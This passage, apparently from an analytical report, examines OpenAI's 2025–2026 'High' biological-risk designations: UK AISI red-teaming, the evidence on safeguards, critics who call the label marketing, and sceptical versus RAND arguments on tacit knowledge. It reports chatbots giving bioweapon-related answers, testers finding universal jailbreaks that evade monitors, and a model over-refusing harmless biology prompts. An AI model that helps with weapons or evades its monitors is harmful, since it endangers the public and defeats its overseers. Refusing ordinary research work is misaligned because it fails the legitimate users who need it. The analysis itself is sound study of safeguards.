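OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published that September, describes the British work in more detail. Testing began in May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product and how it enforces its rules, and retrained its monitors. The testers could see OpenAI's internal policies and its monitoring models' reasoning, and could switch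 off individual protections. Real attackers have none of these advantages, so the seven attacks overstate how easily an ordinary malicious user could have broken the system.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they set off many warnings while doing so. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably flag a malicious person who tried the same thing and eventually get them banned.

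This evidence bears directly on Stein-Perlman's worry, and it is better than the percentages because it concerns the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak. But it doesn't fully answer the worry, because UK AISI's testers could still find such attacks at the end. OpenAI had also switched off account bans for them, so the prediction that an attacker would be banned in time could not be tested. Finally, the published account is OpenAI's, and it doesn't give the number of hours or warnings. A UK AISI report with those two numbers would have settled more than the figure OpenAI cites in the same document, which is over 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns.

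### What happened in use

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2026 that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, which is the nearest thing to a field test of the safeguards. Its sources were current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, as well as policy advisers and weapons researchers. Pearl notes that the report doesn't fully explain how the conversations came to light, though it strongly implies that they were real use and not an exercise.

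Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* adds that OpenAI's systems blocked most of the requests. Some got through, and The Decoder reports that employees thought even high school biology students could have followed some of the answers. According to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, ChatGPT answered questions about infectious agents as well as poisons. The answers about infectious agents are closer to the harm that the High level is about. The article also says the *Journal* found most other chatbots, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, similarly vulnerable.

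The results for OpenAI's three claims are mixed. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse every request for help with weapons, so if these answers came from a product with the same protections, both the training and the monitor failed. But OpenAI's claim about users was only that they couldn't cause severe harm, and none of these accounts describes an attack that followed. The bans are some evidence that enforcement worked.

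But the enforcement record includes only users whom someone noticed, so it can't show how often enforcement misses people. Hundreds of known cases could come from a system that catches nearly everyone or one that catches a small minority. OpenAI would need to estimate the number it missed, for instance by having testers pose as ordinary users, without telling the reviewers, and counting how many the reviewers find.

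OpenAI's response contained no figures either. A spokesperson told the *Journal* that the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger", as Herald Business reports. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for harmful instructions and evaluates every model before release. Pearl reports that the company also said it can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. The safeguards may well have improved, but SecureBio's 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that refusal training remained a weak layer. Those tests left out OpenAI's filters, so they don't describe the whole system.

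The *Journal* also claimed that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025. That would be more serious if it meant that the company had relaxed the protections, but public documents don't show that it did. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' web pages, recorded that in September 2026 OpenAI's page on GPT-5 still included the sentence about taking a precautionary approach. This is weak evidence because companies seldom rewrite launch documents, but OpenAI has also continued to treat later models as High. It might have lowered some internal rating, or the rating of one version of the model. The Decoder doesn't say which, so the claim is only limited evidence against the safeguards.

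### Safety cases before training

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs. Its critics in 2025 had asked for a full argument only by the time a product went on sale. A case written before training can't include refusal rates or jailbreak tests for the new model, because the model doesn't exist yet. For biological misuse, it would have to combine a forecast of the model's capabilities with evidence that similar safeguards have held up on earlier models.

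OpenAI's decision to run High protections on GPT-5, mainly to prepare for its successors, could supply that evidence. The company has used monitors, reviewers and bans on its products since the summer of 2025, and it presumably knows how many people it banned, how many of them came back and how long each jailbreak lasted. Its 2025 argument lacked those numbers, and a safety case for a more capable model would be hard to write without them.

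## The objection that the label costs nothing to apply

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT agent might help an amateur make a biological weapon. It began rolling the agent out to paying subscribers the same day, as *GPT Agent Is Standing By* records. A sceptic can see the warning as marketing, because it implied that the product was unusually powerful, delayed no sales, and earned OpenAI praise for caution. A company with no interest in preventing biological attacks would have had the same reasons to issue it.

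The press coverage shows how easily a warning about a product's risks can make the product look impressive. Semafor reported the bioterrorism warning alongside OpenAI's claim that the agent was comparable to humans on many projects, and Nolan noted the growing competition to build such agents. OpenAI had also warned about its future models a month earlier, when it had no new product to sell (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding*). That could have been early notice to the public or early publicity for the launch.

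### Who has made the charge

Critics were describing OpenAI's warnings as marketing long before it designated any model as High. Technology columnist Brian Merchant argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023) that the startups selling AI want people to fear it. He told Tech Policy Press, in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, that he had noticed the theme as "OpenAI especially" rose to prominence.

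The favourite example is GPT-2, an early language model. IEEE Spectrum's *For Centuries, People Dreamed of a Machine That Can Produce Language* recounts how OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to flood the internet with fake text. OpenAI later released it. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an April 2026 column, argues that the episode only made people more curious about what OpenAI was building, and calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch".

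Other critics suspect a bid for favourable regulation. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested at White House meetings that the government should license trusted AI developers. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* reports that Emad Mostaque, who then ran the rival company Stability AI, said licences "are a kinda moat", meaning a barrier that protects established firms. In September 2026 Conrad Stosz, a former leader at US CAISI, complained that AI companies aren't asking for more government oversight and want to write the audit criteria and pick the auditors themselves, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI cảnh báo rủi ro AI và thúc đẩy kiểm soát* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh.

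The charge that AI companies' warnings are marketing to investors became popular in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* quotes Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, as saying that both companies' talk of a possible slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes a similar point about warnings of human extinction.

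None of these critics was talking about the biology designations of 2025, and some of the best-known versions of the charge aren't about OpenAI. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to sideline its competitors, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) shows that the linguist Emily Bender meant AI companies in general when she complained of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She was speaking to the BBC for an article prompted largely by Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to TechFeed, the philosopher Shannon Vallor said in the same article that portraying AI as supernaturally dangerous makes people feel powerless.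 Anonymous online commenters have accused OpenAI, but of exploiting its own later security scares.

Altman himself has accused a competitor of using fear as marketing. In April 2026 he called Anthropic's handling of Mythos "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). It is harder to accuse Altman of inventing his own fears to sell a product, because he expressed them years before OpenAI had one. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes him writing in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But a sincere belief can still be good for business, so his earlier writing doesn't show why OpenAI applied a particular label in 2025.

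### What would show sincerity

Economists call an action a costly signal of someone's motives if a pretender would lose too much by copying it.

Let *c* be what a step costs the company and *B* what the company gains by looking careful, such as sales, investment or friendlier regulation. Let *v* be the value that a sincere company places on the harm the step would prevent. An insincere company takes the step when *B* is greater than *c*. A sincere company takes it when *B* + *v* is greater than *c*. The step therefore tells them apart only if:

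***B* < *c* < *B* + *v***

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *B* is $30 million and *v* is $40 million.

| Step | Cost | Insincere company | Sincere company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a warning | $1m | Does it | Does it |
| Run serious safeguards | $50m | Doesn't | Does it |
| Withhold the product for a year | $200m | Doesn't | Doesn't |

Only the safeguards are evidence of motive. Given the last row, releasing ChatGPT agent on the day of the warning doesn't prove that OpenAI was insincere, since a sincere company may also decide that a long delay isn't worth it.

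If warnings are very good advertising, as the critics claim, then *B* is large and a company has to spend more to prove that its caution is sincere. Outsiders must also be able to see what the company spent. If a $10 million imitation of the safeguards looks the same from outside as the $50 million version, an insincere company will buy the imitation.

### The label

Publishing the label cost OpenAI almost nothing directly. On that point the critics are right, and the words alone are poor evidence of sincerity.

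But OpenAI could have judged the agent to be below High, as it had judged o3 in April, and nobody outside the company could have proved it wrong. A company that cared only about profit would have found this attractive, because a lower rating would have avoided the duties that come with the High level. A company that wanted only publicity would have preferred to claim that the model was powerful without accepting those duties.

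The label was also an odd advertisement, because OpenAI was selling an assistant for office work and errands, and few of its customers wanted help with virology. OpenAI also wrote that it had "no definitive evidence" of the danger, and it published a trial in which the agent gave contractors no clear advantage. However, the Straits Times column cites studies going back to the 1940s which found that people who admit the weaknesses of their argument are more persuasive, especially to sceptics. If boasting and modesty both count as marketing, the wording of a warning can't show whether the label was marketing, so that has to be judged by what the label cost OpenAI.

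By July, OpenAI had already taken on some of those burdens, because it had tried out early versions of the safeguards on o3. Applying the label therefore added less of a burden than it would have in February. The earlier decision to build the safeguards took more commitment.

### The safeguards

The safeguards are better evidence than the label because they cost OpenAI money and annoyed some of its customers. Refusals are the easiest downside to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares how several models respond to biology prompts without the company's separate monitors.

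| Model | Harmless prompts it didn't wrongly refuse | Prompts useful for science or harm that it handled safely | Severely dangerous prompts that it handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 84.8% | 92.1% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 69.6% | 95.5% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 91.7% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 98.9% | 91.1% | 94.3% |

GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about three in ten harmless biology prompts in this test. Biologists with ordinary questions would have found that irritating, and some presumably turned to a competitor's model. OpenAI's own test set is probably harder than everyday use, so the rate in everyday use may be lower. These figures, and the executives' reported worry about impeding health researchers, are better evidence of the burden than any complaint from a named biologist.

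OpenAI then cut its refusals of harmless questions to about one in a hundred, and lost some protection in the process. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of unsafe answers to prompts that could serve either science or harm roughly doubled, from 4.5% to 8.9%. OpenAI acknowledged a "slight safety regression" compared with GPT-5.5. In August it released an updated Sol that handled 94.5% of those prompts safely, close to GPT-5.4's 95.5%. A sincere company would also want to stop refusing harmless questions, so the change doesn't count much against OpenAI, but it shows that the company was unwilling to keep refusing them as often as GPT-5.4 did.

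Monitoring is a continuing expense. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers to Sol and Terra, the two larger models, that monitor the model's internal activity and pause an answer while another check assesses whether it is harmful. It also reported spending more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on Nvidia's A100 chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $2 an hour, that computing would cost about $1.4 million. The engineers and human reviewers may well cost more, but OpenAI does not give a figure for them in these documents.

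The framework also creates less obvious obligations. OpenAI ordinarily exempts smaller models derived from a larger one that it has judged to be below High, so designating the larger model High removes the exemption. Employees can report suspected breaches of the framework, which the company promises to investigate. Outsiders can quote the published commitments back at OpenAI, and in California a developer that breaks its own safety framework now risks a fine.

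OpenAI's safeguards make it unlikely that the designation was only publicity. The company could have gotten the same headlines by doing much less, because readers of a news story about bioterrorism never see the monitors. But the safeguards don't prove that OpenAI was sincere. A company might also build them to avoid lawsuits or satisfy governments, and outsiders still can't tell how well they work.

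OpenAI's motive makes no difference to someone the monitor blocks, but it matters for predicting what the company will do when protection becomes more expensive or a competitor offers a similar model without it.

### Delay and restriction

Postponing a launch would have been a stronger signal, because competitors were racing to sell agents and each week of delay would have cost OpenAI sales. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI fixed flaws that outside testers had found, which may have taken time, but it doesn't appear to have postponed the launch or kept the agent from ordinary subscribers. It released GPT-5 to both ChatGPT users and outside developers.

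Even withholding a product can cost a company little money. When OpenAI kept back the full GPT-2 in 2019, it had no commercial product and so lost no revenue, and sceptics could call the decision publicity. Anthropic gave up more by restricting Mythos in 2026, yet Altman still called the restriction marketing. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company is holding back a product that is ready for sale or one that is unfinished or too expensive to run. Delay is therefore convincing only when the product is clearly ready and customers clearly want it. ChatGPT agent met both conditions in July 2025, so delaying it would have been convincing.

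OpenAI has since adopted a partial restriction, writing in July 2026 that it could offer GPT-5.6 widely while reserving the most sensitive biological and cybersecurity abilities for trusted users. It loses some business from researchers who don't pass the vetting, but far less than it would by holding back the whole model.

### The clause about rivals

A promise is also less of a burden if the company can easily get out of it. OpenAI's main way out is a clause in its framework that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done so, and it must share information to show that it remains more protective than the rival.

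A reasonable argument for the clause is that if anyone can get the same dangerous help from an unprotected model, OpenAI's refusals prevent less harm but still get in the way of honest biologists. The requirement to announce the change is also valuable, because it would let critics see and dispute it.

But the conditions are weaker than they look. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard OpenAI keeps would be more protective. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the change would meaningfully increase the overall risk. If several companies adopt the same clause and one drops its protections, each of the others can argue that weakening its own adds little to the risk, even though together they would leave the public with very little protection.

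Another part of the framework lets OpenAI accept weaker protection because of a rival without formally lowering its requirements. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. This part of the framework does not separately require OpenAI to announce that it has accepted weaker protection for this reason. OpenAI's general promise to publish its reasoning for major launches might lead it to disclose this, though it may redact or summarise what it publishes.

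The clause limits the strength of OpenAI's commitment as a costly signal. The commitment lasts only while competitors behave reasonably well, which is when it is easiest to keep. A promise to keep the safeguards regardless of competitors would have been a much stronger signal, though harder for a company to make.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. The release of Grok 4 in July 2025 gave it a possible excuse, although xAI's silence about safety would have made it hard to confirm rigorously what that model could do. OpenAI launched with new safeguards anyway, which is modest evidence in its favour.

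### From one agent to almost every chat

The label spread quickly after GPT-5. In August 2025, OpenAI applied it to GPT-5's thinking models but not to the faster model that answered most questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) announced the first of its fast "Instant" models to be treated as High. In July, OpenAI extended the label to all three GPT-5.6 models and noted that smaller, faster members of a model family had never before received it in any category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) then applied it to the new versions that ChatGPT uses for everyday conversation, including with free users.

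| Date | Models | What OpenAI wrote about the biology evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | No definitive evidence; a precautionary choice |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 thinking models | The same admission; "on the cusp"; mainly readiness for later models |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | No reason given |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Three of four tests above their thresholds; "precautionarily treated as High" |
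| August 2026 | Updated Sol and Luna | Three of four tests above their thresholds; no mention of precaution |

A label on nearly every model can't help anyone tell them apart. In August 2025, the label showed that OpenAI considered the thinking models riskier than the faster one. A year later, it applies to both the flagship and the cheapest model in the family. The label also doesn't mean that models have the same safeguards, which OpenAI tailors to each model. OpenAI listed only Sol and Terra as having the new classifiers.

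The superlatives OpenAI uses for each release don't help answer this objection either. In April, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the company's "strongest set of safeguards to date", and less than three months later OpenAI called GPT-5.6's safeguards "our most robust yet". Both claims may be true, but a company could make them at every launch.

The label costs OpenAI more as it covers more models. The company now has to apply High protections to a huge number of ordinary conversations, many of them with users who pay no subscription. A company that wanted only publicity would have kept the label for its flagship, where it attracts the most attention. As the label has spread, it has become less informative about individual models but a somewhat better sign of the company's commitment.

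OpenAI has also given firmer grounds for the label. In July 2026 it published the score that counts as a warning sign on each of its four biology tests for High, which it had not done in 2025. This is much of what critics had asked for.

| Test | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score in July |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) |
| Correcting errors in published procedures | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) |
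| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 84.1% (Terra, counting refusals as correct) |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) |

GPT-5 would have passed at most two of these tests in August 2025. It scored below the median expert on published procedures and below 80% on tacit knowledge, although the tacit knowledge comparison is rough because OpenAI now counts refusals on that test as correct. If OpenAI had required passing a majority of the tests, scores alone wouldn't have justified the label, which fits the company's description of the decision as precautionary.

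The 2026 scores aren't conclusive either. OpenAI warned that two of the tests may be saturated. GPT-5.6 also scored lower than GPT-5.5 on two tests, which OpenAI thought could be noise. SecureBio's outside testing found that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, but the definition of High concerns novices.

OpenAI has now also published thresholds for three tests of the Critical level, which partly closes the gap that its GPT-5.5 documents left. No GPT-5.6 model reached any of them. Sol scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600 on the test of predicting how well engineered viral shells assemble. OpenAI skipped this test in August because the results of the other two were already below their thresholds. It uses a majority rule, so the third result could not have changed the outcome.

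OpenAI has mostly stopped mentioning the missing evidence. In July 2026, it still described the GPT-5.6 designation as precautionary and added that laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". That was more useful than its 2025 admission that it lacked definitive evidence, because it identified the kind of evidence that could reverse the decision. Four weeks later, in its August announcement, OpenAI wrote only that three of four tests were above their thresholds and that it would "therefore continue to treat" the models as High. "Treat as" still implies some doubt, but a reader who first saw the label in August would not learn that OpenAI had ever lacked definitive evidence, or that further studies might lead it to withdraw the label.

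## The doubt that these models make an attack more likely

Some specialists doubt that a chatbot can bring an amateur much closer to a biological weapon. They argue that a lack of written information rarely held attackers back, and that laboratory work depends on skills people can't learn from text. They also argue that few people have the equipment and the privacy to use it, and that biological weapons suit hardly anyone's aims.

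Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI set out most of this argument in 2026 after interviewing biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University and Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University make related arguments from the history of weapons programmes. All three wrote about AI and biology in general and did not discuss OpenAI's designations.

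### Instructions and skill

Scientists published most of the relevant techniques long ago. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, accepts that language models have made them easier to find, but argues that finding them was never the hard part. Biologists learn by apprenticeship, as plumbers and surgeons do. A student can need more than fifty attempts to move a small amount of liquid accurately. A beginner working alone may fail without knowing which small mistake caused it.

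Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar view by interviewing former American and Soviet weapons scientists. On the podcast Hear This Idea, she said they convinced her that the main barrier was access to knowledge, not technology. Her best example is a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that received detailed instructions and samples for an anthrax weapon designed in Russia. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she writes that the plant took five years to produce the weapon. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three years of experiments.

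She distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Individuals have personal skills, some unconscious. Teams have shared knowledge that no single member fully has and that tends to be lost when the team breaks up. Organisations have work habits that help or hinder learning. A lone chatbot user has no team or organisation to learn from.

Her argument also covers troubleshooting, the skill on which AI models have beaten human experts in written tests. A user who lacks basic skills can't tell good advice from bad, and even correct advice doesn't give them the manual skill to carry it out. The experts OpenAI invited to try ChatGPT agent gave this some support when they found errors that could have delayed an attacker by months.

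The Soviet example is strong evidence that instructions alone aren't enough to transfer a weapons programme. It is weaker evidence about amateurs trying to make a small amount of a known agent, because the plant had to supply a state arsenal. Amateurs would have an easier task, but also far less skill and money.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is closer to the case that worries OpenAI. Olvera reports that it had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody, partly because it had started with a harmless strain. A reader who said they had worked with DNA called Olvera's account of tacit knowledge a slight exaggeration, and thought the cult was unusually incompetent and so a poor guide to other groups. Both points are fair, since most laboratory tasks don't need perfect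 technique and one failure doesn't show how often others would fail.

Even the most sceptical of Olvera's interviewees expected that AI-guided, general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise easier to pass on. Vogel, in *AI and Bio Threat Assessments*, likewise calls AI-enabled weapons a distant possibility but says the technology is still at an early stage.

### Thousands of capable people, or dozens

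Skill matters only to people who can get into a suitable laboratory. In Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, two experts estimated how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number in the thousands, and Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute in the dozens.

| Step in the estimate | Sharkey | Montague |
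|---|---|---|
| Starting group | About 100,000 faculty and doctoral students | 400,000–700,000, including industry scientists and technicians |
| Share with basic laboratory skills | 75% | No separate reduction |
| Share with suitable equipment | 20–30% | 10% |
| Share who could manage one especially difficult step | About a third | 10% |
| Share with long, unsupervised access | No reduction | 1% |
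| Result | 6,000–10,000 in academia, and 1.5 to 3 times more with the private sector | 40–70 |

(Multiplying Sharkey's shares strictly gives 5,000–7,500, but the difference is trivial beside the gap between the two experts.)

Most of the gap comes from the assumption about access. Montague thinks only one person in a hundred could use a laboratory for hundreds of days unnoticed. Without that reduction, his estimate would be 4,000–7,000, close to Sharkey's figure for academia. The two also disagreed about the difficult step, but if Montague accepted Sharkey's one-third for it, his estimate would rise only to about 130–230.

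The same numbers give a rough idea of what an AI model could change. If a model could perfectly teach the difficult step to everyone who already had the equipment, Sharkey's estimate would triple and Montague's would rise tenfold, to 400–700. These are upper limits, because no model teaches perfectly. A model could also shorten a secret project, giving colleagues less time to notice it, but couldn't otherwise make them less likely to notice. Access is therefore the sceptics' best argument that chatbots change little, and it rests on one expert's judgment that the figure is 1%.

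Both estimates count trained scientists, whereas the High level is about people with only basic training. To add to the danger in the way OpenAI described, a model would have to make such people capable too. The dispute over tacit knowledge matters because if text can't teach laboratory skill, the capable group stays small, but if it can, the group could grow far beyond either expert's estimate.

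### Why so few people try

Olvera's practitioners also doubt that many capable people would want to carry out a biological attack. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and a government that vaccinated its own people first would give away its plan. Guns, bombs and cyberattacks are cheaper, quicker and more predictable. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. She accepts that AI lowers some barriers to biological weapons, but argues that it also makes the alternatives easier and so gives an attacker little reason to switch.

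This argument works well for attackers with a political goal or a particular enemy. It works less well for those who want to kill as many people as possible, because an uncontrollable disease would appeal to them. Such people are rare, but the doomsday cult Aum did try to cause mass deaths. Even with a chemical weapon, it killed far fewer people than it might have hoped. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that Aum's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13, despite the cult's scientists and wealth.

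A few decades without a catastrophe also give little information about how likely very rare events are. The Forecasting Research Institute's yearly figure for a major human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI. If these figures applied to deliberate attacks alone, the chance of seeing no such attack in 40 years would be about 89% (0.997^40) at the lower rate and about 55% at the higher one. The lack of a catastrophe so far is therefore compatible with either rate, though the rarity of small attacks is better evidence that few people want to try.

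### The 2024 review and its update

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024), the best-known academic statement of the sceptical view, predates OpenAI's decision. It examined whether language models help people gather information for an attack, and whether specialised biological design tools help them make something new. It concluded that the AI models then available posed no immediate risk. Some of the researchers worked for AI companies, including Cohere and Mistral, which had an interest in lighter rules. Others worked at universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body.

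The review relied on four small studies of language models. Three compared AI with the internet alone, and none of those reported a clearly significant gain. In one of the three, Anthropic found "minor uplift" but didn't publish enough detail to show whether it was significant. A small study can easily miss a moderate effect, so although nobody had demonstrated a danger, these results don't rule one out.

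The review's more lasting point is that gathering information is an early stage in a long process, and that no study had connected it to the later stages. The review cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and materials. It presents the number as reassuring, but one of its sources is the biologist Kevin Esvelt's 2022 Senate testimony, which warns in its title of "agents as lethal as nuclear devices". The review's own table rates the barrier to re-creating a known virus as only medium, and the High level concerns known threats.

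Peppin and colleagues have updated their review once, in a version published in June 2025 that added OpenAI's deep research, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and SecureBio's virology test. They noted questions about whether the newer models were close to their developers' risk thresholds, but still called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". They do not appear to have revised the review since OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent the following month, so it can't be taken as their judgment of the designations.

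The evidence for this doubt had also aged quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts. One participant complained that research shaping policy that year had been published in 2024 and had tested models from 2022. The report warns policymakers not to assume that impressive answers mean real ability or that today's obstacles will last.

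### Barak's premise

OpenAI's Boaz Barak shares a premise with the sceptics. In remarks quoted by Fortune, he contrasted biology with nuclear weapons and said its security depends more on "scarcity of knowledge and lab skills". Ouagrham-Gormley had drawn the same contrast in a 2024 podcast that George Mason University (2024) summarised. She thought policymakers overestimate the danger because they base their thinking on nuclear weapons, where scarce materials are the main obstacle, and overlook how hard biological knowledge is to acquire.

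They reach opposite conclusions because Barak combines knowledge and laboratory skill, which Ouagrham-Gormley treats separately. An AI model can plainly supply some knowledge, and Barak said that an unprotected agent could offer advice closer to a subject expert's. It's much less clear that a model can supply laboratory skill. If skill is scarcer than knowledge, his premise supports her conclusion better than his own.

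OpenAI had relied on her side of the argument. Peppin and colleagues quote its 2024 system card for o1, an earlier reasoning model, in which the company said its models did not let non-experts create biological threats because the work needs "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". In June 2025, OpenAI still called physical access to laboratories and materials a barrier, though not an absolute one. By then it was warning that its next models would probably reach High. The written tests behind that warning measured knowledge and planning, so they couldn't show whether the need for hands-on skill had become less of an obstacle.

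### RAND's reply and the Norwegian attacker

In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), a working paper that RAND issued a month before the first designation, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey supply the argument that Barak needed. They say that safety assessments are wrong to treat tacit knowledge as a requirement for making a weapon, and they break technical success down into elements that a language model can put into words. As a test case, they questioned three models from 2024 about producing poliovirus and judged the guidance accurate. The final version came out in December 2025, and in RAND's summary of it they claim that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

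If they are right, OpenAI's designations came more than a year late. One of the three models was ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI never treated as High. Another, Meta's Llama 3.1, has public weights, so no company can add safeguards to the copies people have downloaded.

Their main historical example is Anders Behring Breivik, the far-right extremist who bombed central Oslo in July 2011 and then shot dozens of people at a youth camp. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about the final version, recounts that he had no real scientific training but built a bomb after teaching himself demanding chemistry from the internet. He kept notes that were part laboratory record and part manual. Brent and McKelvey assert that his work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

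The case is good evidence against the view that people can learn such skills only from a teacher. Breivik had to deal with practical problems that his written instructions didn't cover, choose between methods and try again when something failed. That also weakens Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that a novice can't get past faulty guidance.

The comparison with biology is less convincing. Olvera points out that a trace of contamination is usually negligible in chemistry, while in biology a single stray microbe can multiply and ruin a culture. The number and difficulty of the steps also don't show how much hands-on skill they require, since a long procedure can be easier to learn from a description than a short one that takes months of practice. Brent and McKelvey also chose a man who succeeded. A fair estimate of the odds would need to include people who tried something similar and gave up, as well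 as Aum, which failed despite being well funded.

The example is also weak evidence about AI, because Breivik worked without it. OpenAI's framework defines High by comparison with the tools of 2021, and he succeeded with those of 2011. If his case shows that a determined amateur can learn from text, it also suggests that the internet was already enough for such a person. Brent and McKelvey can answer that AI would help people less patient than Breivik. That may be true, but his case can't show it. He also chose a bomb and guns, as Olvera's account of attackers' motives would predict.

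Part of the dispute is about the definition of tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey define it as knowledge that people can't easily articulate, so anything a model explains is no longer tacit. Ouagrham-Gormley rejects such narrow definitions because they leave out the skills that a person, a team or an organisation builds up through practice. Both sides could agree that a model can describe a technique accurately, but they disagree about whether someone who reads the description can then do the work. Questioning a chatbot doesn't test whether the reader can.

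Other writers agree with RAND to varying degrees. The Belfer Center at Harvard thinks that AI tools can help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge", which lowers barriers for inexperienced people. Richard Moulange, who studies AI and biosecurity, described on the 80,000 Hours podcast how AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria had worked in the laboratory. But scientists with a laboratory produced that result, so it is better evidence of what experts can do than of what amateurs can do.

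### Three different doubts

Sceptics and their critics often talk past each other because the doubt takes three forms, and each has different consequences for what OpenAI did. The earlier rule, *p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, makes the differences clearer. (*p* is the chance that the model has reached High, and *L* the expected harm if it has and runs without safeguards.)

| Claim | What it says about the rule | Does it conflict with OpenAI's decision? |
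|---|---|---|
| The models give novices no meaningful help | *p* is close to zero | Only if the sceptic is nearly certain |
| The models give some help, but attacks will stay rare | *L* is smaller than people fear | Not by itself |
| The help may be real, but safeguards should wait for better evidence | The safeguards cost more than they are worth for now | Yes, directly |

The first claim is compatible with OpenAI's admission that it had no definitive evidence. A sceptic could think it 80% likely that ChatGPT agent gave novices no real help and still support the safeguards, because a 20% chance of real help was enough to justify them in the earlier illustration. The 2024 review doesn't justify near-certainty about the agent, which didn't exist at the time.

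Olvera's position is close to the second claim. High describes what a model can do, but how often attacks happen depends mostly on people. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 capable people and that one in 100,000 would ever attempt an attack. The expected number of attackers is 0.1. If AI triples the number of capable people, the expected number of attackers rises to 0.3, so an attack remains unlikely even though AI has tripled the risk. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes the same distinction, noting that models have improved markedly on biological tests but that the consequences for society remain unclear.

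The rarity of attacks can still be an objection to the safeguards if it makes the expected harm small enough. In the earlier illustration, the safeguards would stop being worthwhile if *L* fell from $1.2 billion a year to below $500 million. A sceptic who thinks attacks are that much less likely than the calculation assumed could therefore reject the decision, but would be making the third claim and would need to defend a figure for the cost.

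The third claim contradicts OpenAI's decision because the company chose not to wait. Ouagrham-Gormley comes closest to making it. She warns against regulation as the first response to possible misuse, and wants researchers to watch how scientists use AI in real laboratories before governments write rules. She is concerned about government regulation that could hold back useful medicine and industry. A company's voluntary monitors do less of that, but they do some, as GPT-5.4's refusals of harmless biology prompts showed. Those refusals are a better argument that precaution came too early than the rarity of attacks is.

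## What experiments have found about help to novices

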